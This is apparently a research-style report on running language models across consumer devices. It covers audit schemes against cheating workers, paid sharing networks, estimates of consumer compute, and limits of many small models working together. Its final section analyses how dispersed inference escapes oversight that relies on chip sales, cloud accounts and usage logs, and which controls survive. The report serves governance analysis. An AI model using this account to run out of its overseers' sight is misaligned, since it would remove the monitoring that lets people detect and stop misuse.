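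Contests don't deter modest cheating very well. In Wang and colleagues' tests, an 8-billion-parameter model won 57% of its contests and a 4-billion-parameter model won 53%. If 5% of requests become contests, a worker that secretly switches to the smaller model loses only one more contest in every 500 requests. Honesty is more profitable only if the prize and the penalty together are worth more than 500 times what the worker saves on each request by switching.

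### Audits that make cheating unprofitable

Lin and Zhang argue that a network doesn't need to catch every cheat. It only has to make cheating a losing bet, which it does if:

audit chance × detection rate × money at stake ≥ gain from cheating

The network holds each payment for seven days, and a worker caught cheating loses all the pay still on hold. Workers can't predict which jobs will be audited, because the selection depends on a random number published only after the worker has delivered the answer and the network has logged a receipt. Anyone can repeat the selection, so the gateway can't secretly exempt favored workers.

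Suppose a worker does 2,000 jobs a day and has 14,000 payments at stake after a week. Cheating on one job gains it at most one payment, because honest work is profitable only if the computing costs less than the job pays. If audits catch 90% of the cheating they examine, each job needs at least a 1 ÷ (0.9 × 14,000), or 1 in 12,600, chance of being audited to remove the incentive to cheat. Lin and Zhang double this for safety, giving 0.32 audits a day, or about one every three days.

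A worker with 200 jobs a day has a tenth as much at stake, so each job needs ten times the chance of an audit, which is again 0.32 audits a day. The share of jobs that need auditing therefore falls as workers get busier. The network would have to audit about a third of the jobs done by a machine that does one a day. New workers have nothing at stake and could return under a new name after being caught, so the network audits them heavily at first, with 16 to 26 checks before their withheld pay builds up.

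A false flag, an audit that wrongly accuses an honest worker, costs that worker a week's pay. If 1% of audits of honest jobs are false flags, a worker audited 0.32 times a day loses a week's pay about every 315 days, or 2.2% of its income. At the minimum audit rate, it loses 1.1%. Lin and Zhang assume that workers will accept a loss of at most 1%, so the false-flag rate can't exceed 0.9%, or 0.45% with their safety margin. Withholding two weeks' pay instead of one wouldn't help, because it would halve the number of audits needed but double the cost of each false flag.

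The limit depends on how much loss an owner will tolerate. One who accepted a loss of 3% would stay in the network at a false-flag rate of 1%. Appeals would also overturn some mistakes. The bigger problem is that nobody has measured the false-flag rate on a mixed network of home machines. Karvonen and colleagues evaluated their detectors at a false-flag rate of 1%, slightly above Lin and Zhang's limit. They could probably set a stricter threshold and still catch nearly all crude cheating, but small deviations on unfamiliar hardware would be harder to detect.

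The scheme also conflicts with privacy, because an auditor needs the original prompt and the service has to keep it until the waiting period ends. A worker may also gain more than its pay by selling the prompts it reads, which is another reason Lin and Zhang keep sensitive work away from strangers. They also assume in their calculation that auditors don't conspire with workers and that workers value the withheld pay.

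### How owners get paid

BeeNet pays in internal credits worth a tenth of a cent each. Darkbloom pays in dollars through the payment company Stripe, according to *Explained simply*, an unsigned guide to the network. It also says that Eigen Labs pays owners of larger Macs about $10 to $40 a month just for staying online. Belshaw, in *An AI (compute) cooperative*, describes a Mac-only group called co/core whose members earn one unit of computing for each unit they give.

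All of these need a record of who owes what. Without a trusted bookkeeper, a machine could spend the same credit twice. In WWW.Serve's design, every machine keeps a copy of the accounts, and a payment counts once a majority of the other machines confirm it. Wang and colleagues used a single shared ledger in their experiments, so they haven't shown that the majority system works among strangers.

### What was running in 2026

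| Network | Who contributes machines | Models | Active machines | Known earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mesh LLM | Anyone, or an invited group | More than 40, up to 235 billion parameters | Not published | No payment described |
| Buzz | Members of one online community | Models available through Mesh LLM | Not published | No payment described |
| Nvidia PAIR | One household | Whatever the owner has installed | 3 in Nvidia's demonstration | None |
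| WWW.Serve | Researchers | Up to 32 billion parameters in tests | 4 to 8 in scheduling tests | Test credits only |
| BeeNet | Graphics card owners the operator admits | At least 2 | Not published | $0.056 per million output tokens |
| Darkbloom | Mac owners | Gemma 4 26B and gpt-oss-20b | 78 online at one point, according to its dashboard | About $6 in 30 days for the top earner in May |
| Salad | Gaming PC owners | Not given | More than 60,000 a day, by the company's count | Not given |
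| Evolving Edge | Owners of idle PCs | Smaller open models | Not published; open beta | Not given |
| Far Labs | Owners of idle PCs | Smaller open models | Not yet launched in early September | Not given |

Some of these networks avoid the problem of trust by not admitting strangers. Iroh's *Buzz* describes a workspace from the payments company Block in which people and AI agents work together. The workspace includes Mesh LLM, and members can choose to let others in the same community use their machines.

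PAIR, which Nvidia released in September, links only computers on one home network, and the user has to approve each one. It sends each request to a single machine that is awake, not too busy and has exactly the right model, rather than splitting a model across machines. In Nvidia's demonstration, five AI agents sorted a household's inbox in 18 minutes on one laptop, and in under 9 minutes when the laptop shared the work with an RTX 5090 machine and a DGX Spark. Few homes have those two machines.

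Among the networks open to strangers, only Salad reports a large number of devices, 60,000 graphics cards. The company's figure doesn't show how many of the cards were running language models or for how long. HotHardware's *Get Paid To Run AI* reports that Far Labs hopes to draw on an estimated 3 billion idle graphics chips, but that is how many are thought to exist, not how many anyone is using. Far Labs also advertises delays of 100 ms or less while splitting models between machines, but four household links at 30 ms each would add 120 ms.

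The best evidence on earnings comes from Darkbloom, and it is discouraging. When Christopher tried the company's calculator in May, it estimated that a single Mac would earn $280 to $600 a month. The top earner on the network had made about $6 in 30 days, or $3.50 after electricity. The public version had only just opened, so low demand was unsurprising. But in October, Tom's Hardware's *Firm that lets you rent out your idle Mac for AI inference* reported that earnings had dropped to $1.23 a day. Even if that figure was for a single Mac, it comes to only $37 a month before electricity.

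Finding customers seems to be a bigger problem for these networks than finding machines. At Darkbloom's listed price for Gemma 4 26B, $6 pays for about 36 million output tokens. A gaming card with enough requests could generate that many in just over six hours at the 1,600 tokens per second in Lin and Zhang's example. Darkbloom's prices are already half of what it says other providers charge, so it has little room to attract customers by cutting them further.

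The networks still depend on some central services. BeeNet's operator runs the gateway, the audits and the payments, and Eigen Labs matches every Darkbloom request to a Mac. Buzz keeps a central relay for membership and for finding machines, though prompts don't pass through it. Even Mesh LLM needs somewhere to store its models. Its *GLM 5.1 UD Q3 K S layers* package on the model-sharing site Hugging Face holds 335 GB of weights in 79 separate layer files, so each machine can download only the layers it will run.

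By late 2026, the software for sharing models worked, and the audit methods looked promising for uniform hardware. But apart from Salad, no network of strangers' machines had published evidence of more than a small number of users, and none had shown that ordinary owners could earn a worthwhile amount from language models. For now, sharing looks most practical within a household, an office or another group whose members already trust each other, because nobody has to be paid or audited.

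## How much AI work the world's consumer devices could do

Salad, Darkbloom and similar networks use a tiny part of the hardware people own. Roughly 5 billion smartphones are in use worldwide. Microsoft has reported about 1.4 billion active Windows devices, but many belong to employers, so 1 billion is a reasonable guess for personally owned computers, including Macs. About 200 million of these probably have a gaming graphics card. Nobody publishes a full count of devices by memory size, so any estimate of how much AI work they could do depends on rough assumptions.

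### How many copies could run at once

The number of copies of a model running at any moment is:

copies = devices × share with enough memory × share of owners taking part × usable hours per day ÷ 24

A phone-sized model with 4 billion parameters takes up 2 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter, or about 3 GB with its cache and working space. Many phones in use can't spare that much for one app, so the middle case assumes 30% of phones and 70% of computers could run the model.

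Far fewer devices can hold a model that needs 20 GB. If 5% of gaming computers have a graphics card with at least 24 GB of memory, that is 10 million machines. Another 15 million Macs might have enough shared memory. The high case is 100 million machines because it also counts gaming computers that can keep part of a sparse model in main memory, as InsiderLLM did with Qwen4-35B-A3B on a 12 GB card.

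Most devices are asleep or in use for much of the day. A phone could work for about eight hours overnight while it charges, but some phones will be away from Wi-Fi, too warm or set to save power. The middle case assumes four hours a day for every type of device. Metered connections are mainly a problem for downloading the model, because text takes very little data.

If every owner of a suitable device took part, the results would be:

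| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones that can run the phone-sized model | 15% | 30% | 50% |
| Computers that can run it | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Machines that can run the 20 GB model | 10 million | 25 million | 100 million |
| Usable hours per day | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| **Copies of the phone-sized model at once** | 104 million | 367 million | 1.1 billion |
| **Copies of the 20 GB model at once** | 0.8 million | 4.2 million | 33 million |

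These are worldwide averages, but phones in any one country would mostly be free at the same time, during that country's night. A copy that had to run all day would also need to move between about six devices in the middle case, and each new device would have to reprocess the text so far.

### How many owners would take part

Volunteer computing, in which owners donate their devices' idle time to science, provides the best record of what people contribute. Folding@home, which simulates how proteins move, had around 30,000 active devices before the Covid-19 pandemic. It began studying the virus in early 2020 and had more than a million devices within months. The project's researchers later estimated its peak at 1.01 exaFLOP/s, or about a billion billion calculations per second, from about 280,000 graphics chips and 4.8 million processor cores. Participation then fell steeply as public interest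 faded.

Even at that peak, when a global emergency and plenty of publicity motivated people, a million devices were about 0.1% of personal computers.

People who sign up also often stop taking part. BOINC is a program that lets volunteers choose among many scientific projects. Its best-known project, SETI@home, searched radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial life. In June 2013 it had about 1.4 million registered computers, but only about 145,000 were active. If a network reports how many machines are registered, the number working may therefore be only a tenth of that.

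Paid networks might attract more people than volunteer science projects did, but they haven't yet. Salad, the largest paid network in the previous section, reports 60,000 graphics cards a day. The low case below assumes 0.1% participation, about the level of Folding@home's peak. The middle case assumes 1%, which no project has come close to. The high case assumes 25%, which would probably require a manufacturer to build the sharing of computing power into its devices and turn it on by default.

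| | Low (0.1% take part) | Middle (1%) | High (25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the phone-sized model at once | 104,000 | 3.7 million | 283 million |
| Copies of the 20 GB model at once | 830 | 42,000 | 8.3 million |

The estimate depends most on participation, which differs by a factor of 250 between the low and high cases. All the other assumptions together account for a factor of 11 for the phone-sized model and 40 for the 20 GB model. For the 20 GB model, the number of machines that can hold it matters second most, differing by a factor of 10. Better data on memory sizes would hardly narrow the overall range.

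These participation rates are for people sharing their devices with others. Many more people might run a model for themselves, since they wouldn't need to trust anyone or wait for payment. But a model that runs only when its owner asks a question is idle nearly all the time, so few of these models would be running at any given moment.

By comparison, Li and Bye estimated that data centers could run at least 33 million frontier-model agents. For the 20 GB model, which is much weaker, the middle case is about a thousandth of that number and the high case is a quarter.

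### How much text they would write

How much text these copies would generate also depends on their speed. Based on HybridInfer's tests on hot phones, 8 tokens per second is a reasonable middle figure for the phone-sized model on a phone. The same model might run at 15 tokens per second on a computer. The 20 GB model could plausibly run at 40 tokens per second on a good gaming card or Mac.

If 1% of owners took part, the phone-sized copies would generate about 37 million tokens per second and the 20 GB copies 1.7 million. If 25% took part, under the more generous assumptions, the phone-sized copies would generate about 4.6 billion tokens per second.

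Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's newest data center chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, could generate 500 million tokens per second with prompts of 128,000 tokens, or 20 billion with prompts of 8,000. Both figures are for Kimi K2.6, which has 250 times as many parameters as the phone-sized model. Epoch AI also estimated Google's output across all its services at roughly 130 million tokens per second, so the middle case would produce less than a third as much as Google alone.

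Batching, which handles requests from many users at once, could improve the result for the larger machines. If each of the 42,000 copies in the middle case ran on a card that generated 1,600 tokens per second this way, as in Lin and Zhang's example, together they would generate 67 million tokens per second. This assumes short texts and a steady supply of requests.

### Consumer devices and data center chips compared

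A count of copies doesn't show how much hardware each copy runs on. Data center computing is usually measured in H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines by how many 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second, relative to Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, and that perhaps 12 to 16 million of them were already running.

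The total is much higher now. The stock tripled in 2025, so it grew by about 13 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions have been growing about 2.5-fold a year, which implies another 33 million in 2026 and a total slightly above 50 million. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that computing capacity has grown 2.6-fold a year, which gives almost the same answer. The 50 million figure is uncertain because most of the underlying sales estimates could be off by about half in either direction.

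An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second (990 teraFLOP/s), so 50 million of them supply about 50,000 exaFLOP/s. The table gives rough averages for the consumer devices in use, old ones included:

| | Number | Arithmetic at 16 bits | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 5 billion | 1 teraFLOP/s | 6 GB | 30 GB/s |
| Ordinary computer | 800 million | 2 teraFLOP/s | 10 GB | 50 GB/s |
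| Gaming card | 200 million | 50 teraFLOP/s | 10 GB | 300 GB/s |

The total memory in data centers can be estimated from Nvidia's rack sales. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold 27,000 racks with 13.4 TB of memory each and 21,000 with 20.7 TB each, by Epoch AI's count, or about 0.8 million TB in total. These racks made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power, so all AI chips together probably had around 2 million TB. If memory has since grown as fast as computing power, the total is now about 5 million TB.

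Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped since 2022 have a total memory bandwidth of 68 to 75 million TB per second. That roughly matches 20 million H100s at 3.35 TB per second each, so the estimate probably describes the end of 2025. If the total has grown 2.5-fold since then, it would now be about 175 million TB per second. At the 4.1-fold annual growth that Epoch AI reports, it would be nearly 290 million.

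| | All consumer devices | Data center AI chips, late 2026 | Consumer total as a share of data centers' | The same, at four usable hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 16,600 exaFLOP/s | 50,000 exaFLOP/s | 34% | 6% |
| Memory capacity | 40 million TB | 5 million TB | 800% | 130% |
| Memory bandwidth | 250 million TB/s | 175–290 million TB/s | 86–143% | 14–24% |

Consumer devices together have far more memory than data centers, about the same bandwidth and much less capacity for arithmetic. The lead in memory is the least useful of these results because three-quarters of that memory is in phones, in pieces of a few gigabytes, and the operating system and other apps take up much of it. The memory could hold an enormous number of small models, but slow links between devices keep it from holding many large ones.

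Bandwidth best measures how fast devices could answer one user at a time, but arithmetic capacity is a better measure for bulk work, where data centers gain most from batching. Gaming cards supply 60% of the consumer devices' arithmetic capacity, though they are only about 3% of the devices, so a network built for bulk work could do almost entirely without phones.

The comparison is a little unfair to consumer devices, because much of the data center total is used for training models and choosing what people see on social media rather than for running chatbots or agents. The estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents for five leading AI developers at the end of 2025. OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between research and inference. If the others did the same, the five used about 3 million H100-equivalents for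 inference. All the world's consumer devices, working four hours a day, would supply about 2.8 million.

That near-tie requires every owner to take part, and it is already out of date. OpenAI's computing power had been quadrupling each year, and Epoch AI expected about the same in 2026. If the stock of data center chips grows 2.5-fold again by late 2027 and consumer devices don't change, the consumer share of arithmetic will fall from 34% to about 13%, and consumer devices' eightfold lead in memory will shrink to about threefold. These figures understate the shift because newer data center chips are better suited to inference. According to Epoch AI, capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold.

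### Could a quarter of US home computers match a million H100s?

A claim that circulated in June 2026 held that a quarter of US home PCs would supply 1.25 to 2.5 exaFLOP/s, and that this would match one to two million H100s. For comparison, Anthropic used about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

The conversion is wrong by a factor of almost a thousand. A million H100s supply about 990 exaFLOP/s at 16 bits, so 1.25 to 2.5 exaFLOP/s matches only about 1,300 to 2,500 of them.

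But the claim also greatly underestimates home computers. If US households own about 120 million PCs, a quarter of them is 30 million, and the stated total works out to 42 to 83 billion operations per second for each. The graphics chip in an ordinary laptop can do about 2 trillion per second. The two mistakes largely cancel each other out.

If one in five of the 30 million machines has a gaming card, the averages used above give these results:

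| Measure | Total for 30 million PCs | H100s with the same total | At four usable hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 348 exaFLOP/s | 350,000 | 59,000 |
| Memory bandwidth | 3 million TB/s | 900,000 | 150,000 |
| Memory capacity | 0.3 million TB | 3.75 million | 625,000 |

Measured by arithmetic, as in the claim, the PCs have about a third of the capacity of a million H100s, or a seventeenth with a realistic estimate of idle hours. Their total bandwidth nearly matches that of a million H100s, but only if all the PCs run day and night.

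The 30 million machines would also use more electricity than the 350,000 H100s that could do the same amount of arithmetic. At 200 W per gaming card and 30 W per ordinary computer, the machines would draw about 1.9 GW. The H100s would draw about 0.5 GW, counting 700 W for each and doubling the total to cover the overheads that Epoch AI considers typical of data centers.

The assumption that a quarter of owners would join is harder to defend than any of these figures. It would require 30 million US computers, about 30 times as many devices as Folding@home had worldwide at its peak. If 0.1% of US home PCs took part instead, each for four hours a day, they would do about as much arithmetic as 230 H100s.

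## Whether many small models can do the work of one large model

If 1% of owners took part, consumer devices could run about 42,000 copies of a 20 GB model at once. On separate small jobs, such as translating a million product descriptions, more copies would get more work done. Together, the copies can also solve a problem that a single copy usually fails to solve, but only if the model succeeds occasionally and there is a way to tell its successes from its failures.

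### Many tries at one problem

Models choose tokens partly at random, so a model that fails at a problem may succeed on another try. If each independent try succeeds with probability p, all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50 tries. If the model's chance of success on each try is zero, more tries don't help.

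A model's average test score doesn't show how much it would gain from repeated tries. A model that scores 5% might have a 5% chance on every problem, in which case 50 tries would solve about 92% of them. Or it might always solve the same 5% of problems and never solve the others, in which case its score would stay at 5%. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that calculating the gain from the average score overstates it whenever some problems are harder than others.

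The overstatement can be very large. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) gave models up to 10,000 tries per problem and counted a problem as solved if any try was right. The last column shows what the formula would predict if all problems were equally hard.

| Model and test | One try | Many tries | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, real software bugs (SWE-bench Lite) | 15.9% | 56% (250 tries) | Almost 100% |
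| Pythia-160M, math problems (MATH) | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 tries) | Almost 100% |
| Gemma-2B, programming contests (CodeContests) | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 tries) | 86% |
| Pythia models of every size, CodeContests | 0% | 0% (10,000 tries) | 0% |

Repeated tries still bring large gains. With 250 tries, the DeepSeek model solved more bugs than the best single-try system of the time, which solved 43%. With five tries, it solved more than GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet did with one, for less than a third of the price.

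Brown and colleagues also compared a small and a large Llama 3 model using equal amounts of computing. The 8-billion-parameter model, which could make more attempts, solved more math problems than the 70-billion-parameter one. The larger model almost always did better on programming contest problems.

### Picking out the right answer

A right answer among thousands of wrong ones is useful only if someone can find it. Programmers can run tests on code, and software such as Lean can check a formal proof, so extra tries solve more problems in those fields. Most other work has no such check. When Brown and colleagues raised the number of tries from 100 to 10,000 on the MATH benchmark, Llama-3-8B's chance of producing at least one right answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the accuracy of the best automatic method for choosing one answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

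Small models are also worse at recognizing good work. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) had Qwen3.5-9B attempt each task in two sets of command-line tasks 32 times, then asked different models to pick the attempt most likely to have succeeded.

| Method | TBLite (100 tasks) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, one try | 42.0% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B picks from its own 32 tries | 54.2% | 35.8% |
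| GLM-5.2 picks from the same 32 tries | 64.6% | 44.0% |
| A perfect checker picks from the same 32 tries | 85.0% | 56.2% |
| GLM-5.2, one try | 72.8% | 62.3% |

The small model beats a single try by GLM-5.2 on the easier set if a perfect checker selects among the small model's tries. Without that checker, it is well behind on both sets, even with 32 tries. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded once in 32 tries but rated 31 of them as successes.

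### Voting and shared mistakes

When no checker is available, a system can run many copies of a model and choose their most common answer. This voting makes the model's more likely answer even more likely to be chosen, whether or not it is right. Suppose a question has two plausible answers and the copies err independently. If each copy is right 60% of the time, a majority of 101 copies is right 98% of the time, but if each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 2% of the time.

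The right answer can win with well under half the votes if the wrong votes are split among many different answers. Bay and Yearick analyzed 256 tries by a 1-billion-parameter Llama model at each of 500 math problems. A single try was right about 27% of the time. Voting raised this to 45%, with little improvement after 64 tries. Using a perfect checker to select the answer would have raised it to 88%.

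Voting doesn't easily make up for a weaker model. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, entered two OpenAI models in a contest of 50 olympiad-level math problems, with each model voting among eight attempts per problem. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, averaged 39.3 points, and gpt-oss-20b averaged 31.0. With 32 attempts, the smaller model's score fell to 26, but only because all the attempts shared one chip and a five-hour limit. A network with a separate machine for each attempt would avoid that problem.

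How much voting or averaging helps depends on whether the copies make the same mistakes. If ρ is the correlation between two copies' errors, then:

effective number of answers = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the answers have a correlation of 0.3, 30 of them are equivalent to about 3.1 independent answers, and adding more copies of the model cannot raise that number above 1 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 3.3.

Copies of one model share all their weights, so the correlation can be much higher than that. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 open-weight models for rough estimates of 529 quantities. The typical correlation between copies was 0.906, so 30 copies were equivalent to only 1.1 independent answers. Averaging 30 estimates reduced the error by 1.7%. If a model's estimates are typically ten times too high, averaging more of them doesn't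 correct that. Three rounds of discussion made the copies agree far more closely but didn't reduce the error they shared.

This limit applies to voting and averaging. With a reliable checker, one correct answer is enough, so running more copies helps as long as the model has some chance of solving the problem.

Combining different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to questions with four choices. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models from seven families was equivalent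 to about two independent judges.

Models voting together can do worse than the best of them alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but voting gave no way to tell which one.

Better ways of choosing among the models' answers may recover some of this. *Fortytwo* (Larin, Naumenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a decentralized network in which models compare answers in pairs, and models with a better record of judging get more weight. The paper reports a score of 85.9% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 68.7% when the same models voted. However, these figures come from the network's own developers, and Qwen3.8-27B now scores higher on its own.

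### Teams of agents

Agents can also divide a job between them. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with small teams that used the same total computing, across 260 configurations. In some teams, a coordinator assigned the work and checked the results. In others, the agents worked separately and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them.

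| Task | Single agent's success | Change with separate agents | Change with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

The changes are relative, so the coordinated teams raised success in financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%. That work is easy to divide, because one agent can read company filings while another follows the news. In Minecraft, a single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three steps. A team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, even though every agent could already see the inventory. It used much of its budget on messages.

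Teams tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Small models often score below that on hard tasks, so they might gain more from teamwork than the commercial models in this study did. But the teams had at most four agents, so the results are weak evidence about teams of thousands.

In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team of agents only tied with a single agent even when the team had two to three times as much computing. That result is relevant here because people with idle devices may have computing to spare, which could make a comparison at equal computing too strict.

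Some of the reported benefit of teamwork comes from extra tries. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audited nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single try. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared once the single model also got several tries. In one of the studies, single answers were right 67.0% of the time on average, debates among five agents 71.5%, and a simple vote among five answers 74.7%.

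Discussion can add information only if the agents have seen different things. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) found that single agents match or beat teams that use the same number of reasoning tokens. Tran and Kiela expect teams to become competitive when a single agent can't make good use of all the text it is given. This could favor teams on consumer devices, where memory limits how much text each model can hold. For example, several devices might each read part of a long archive.

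Larger teams also need more coordination. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that in web development tasks, token use per agent was lowest in teams of about eight and rose in larger teams.

### Long chains of steps

When each step of a task depends on the one before, extra copies of a small model can't start later steps early. They can attempt the whole chain many times, but the number of attempts needed grows very quickly with the chain's length. The table shows how many independent attempts give a 50% chance of at least one run without errors.

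| Success rate per step | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2 attempts | 5 attempts |
| 95% | 117 attempts | About 20,000 attempts |

A difference of four percentage points per step becomes a difference of thousands of copies. Someone would also have to recognize the flawless run.

There is a way around this if the steps are small and someone can specify them in advance, because copies can then vote on each step before moving to the next. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used this method on Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. With 20 disks it takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, just over a million. For every move, their system collected answers until one led by k votes. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability:

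pᵏ ÷ (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

A model that is right 99% of the time has almost no chance of making a million moves without a mistake. Requiring one answer to lead by three votes before each move raises the chance to about 34%, and requiring a lead of four raises it to 99%.

Relatively small models without step-by-step reasoning were enough. But the researchers divided the task into steps themselves, and the method works only if the right answer is the most likely one at each step. A large software project or scientific study rarely comes already divided into steps, and if the plan is bad, voting on the later steps can't fix it.

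### Which work suits many small models

| Work | What more copies add |
|---|---|
| Labeling, translation, summaries of separate documents | More items finished, at the same quality |
| Mass messaging | More messages, and replies show which ones worked |
| Code with good tests, formal proofs, other searches with a checker | Solutions to harder problems, if the model sometimes succeeds |
| Questions with a definite answer but no checker | A modest gain that soon levels off |
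| Research that divides into separate parts | Sometimes a large gain, with good coordination |
| Long projects whose steps depend on one another | Little, and sometimes a loss |
| Problems beyond the model's reach | Nothing |

The entries for translation and mass messaging are based on how the work can be divided, not on experiments. For labeling, *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of the same item by one model gave only as much information as one to two independent ratings. Extra copies of a model are therefore more useful for labeling new items than for checking one another's labels.

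### OpenAI's 10,000 agents

In September 2026 OpenAI used AI agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, proving that the equations of fluid motion can produce infinite speeds. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents worked at once, wrote about 130 billion tokens, and found the proof after 88 hours.

That averages roughly 41 tokens per second for each agent, about what a good gaming card might manage with a 20 GB model. At that speed, 42,000 copies on consumer devices would write 130 billion tokens in less than a day. The same number of tokens would cost $6.5 million at the price Willison used for GPT-6 Astra's output.

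The problem suited a large group in some ways, because different agents could pursue different approaches and Lean could check the finished proof. OpenAI's researchers guided the work. They passed useful ideas between groups and gave the agents an earlier result on a related problem, which nearly 100 agents had found in about 50 hours.

But every agent ran an unreleased model that OpenAI describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. Qwen3.8-27B almost always fails at far easier scientific tasks. Its chance of solving a problem that had been open for about 90 years is probably so close to zero that no realistic number of copies would make up for it.

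## What dispersal hides and which controls remain

OpenAI could have stopped its 10,000 agents at any time, because they ran on computers the company controlled. Nobody has that power over models running on thousands of separately owned computers. But the owners still depend on the companies that train and publish models, and what the owners do to other people with a model can still be discovered.

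### What makes data center inference visible

Inference in a data center leaves four kinds of evidence:

- **Chip sales.** In 2024, Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for designing data center graphics chips at over 90%, so one company's sales were a good guide to where the hardware went.
- **Buildings and power.** A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 MW. Only about 140 data centers in the world were in the class above 100 MW in 2023.
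- **Cloud accounts.** Most people who need a lot of computing rent it, so a provider has their payment details and can check who they are, as a bank does.
- **Logs of use.** The company running a model can see the prompts and answers. Puri mentions that OpenAI shut down several accounts that were using its models for cyberattacks.

Chip sales and buildings show how much AI a company could run, but not which models it runs or what for. A government that found a data center would still need the owner to report what the computers were doing. Accounts and logs contain that information, but someone who runs Qwen3.8-27B on a gaming card creates neither. The card's power use also reveals little. The 25 MW that supplies the cluster could run about 70,000 gaming cards, one per home, and no home's power use would stand out.

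Accounts and logs help only if the provider is willing to use them. None of the twenty methods Ansari rated was adequate against a technically strong state that runs the models itself. Dispersal therefore removes a kind of oversight that works best on the customers of a cooperative company.

### Which advantages of governing hardware disappear

Consumer devices share only some of the four properties that make data center chips useful for governing AI:

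| Property | Data center chips | Consumer devices |
|---|---|---|
| Detectable | Large buildings with unusual power use | Fails: AI use looks like ordinary household power use |
| Excludable | Sellers and cloud companies can refuse a customer | Mostly fails: billions of people already own devices |
| Countable | Outsiders can estimate both capacity and use | Half holds: sales are known, but not how many owners run AI |
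| Few suppliers | A handful of companies design and make the chips | Holds, but restrictions would affect nearly every buyer |

The last property, concentrated supply, survives dispersal because the same few factories make advanced chips for data centers, phones and laptops. In 2020, the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the market for making the most advanced chips designed by other companies. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data center AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips in 2022. Controls on those chips inconvenience few people, but extending them to other high-end chips would restrict the sale of phones and computers to stop a small minority of their uses.

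Sastry and colleagues left small models to be governed by other policies, but they still expected computing power to indicate who could run the most inference. That expectation has held up well, because anyone who wants to run millions of capable agents still needs data centers.

### How abilities spread

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, examine the effects of cheaper training, which comes from better chips and algorithms. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. As costs fall, more people can afford to train a model with a given ability, which they call the access effect. The same budget also buys a better model, which they call the performance effect.

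The performance effect also benefits the largest investors, so they usually reach new abilities first and can keep their lead while older abilities spread. The lead shrinks where better performance stops being useful. For example, once models recognize handwritten digits almost perfectly, the leader has little left to improve and others catch up.

Dangerous abilities will probably follow the same pattern. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz use the term "critical period" for the time between when a leading company discovers an ability and when that ability becomes widely available. They want leading companies to use this period to warn governments and to build defenses with their better models. Anthropic did something similar in 2026, after its Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown weaknesses in major operating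 systems and browsers. The company gave a small group of trusted organizations early access to the model so that they could prepare.

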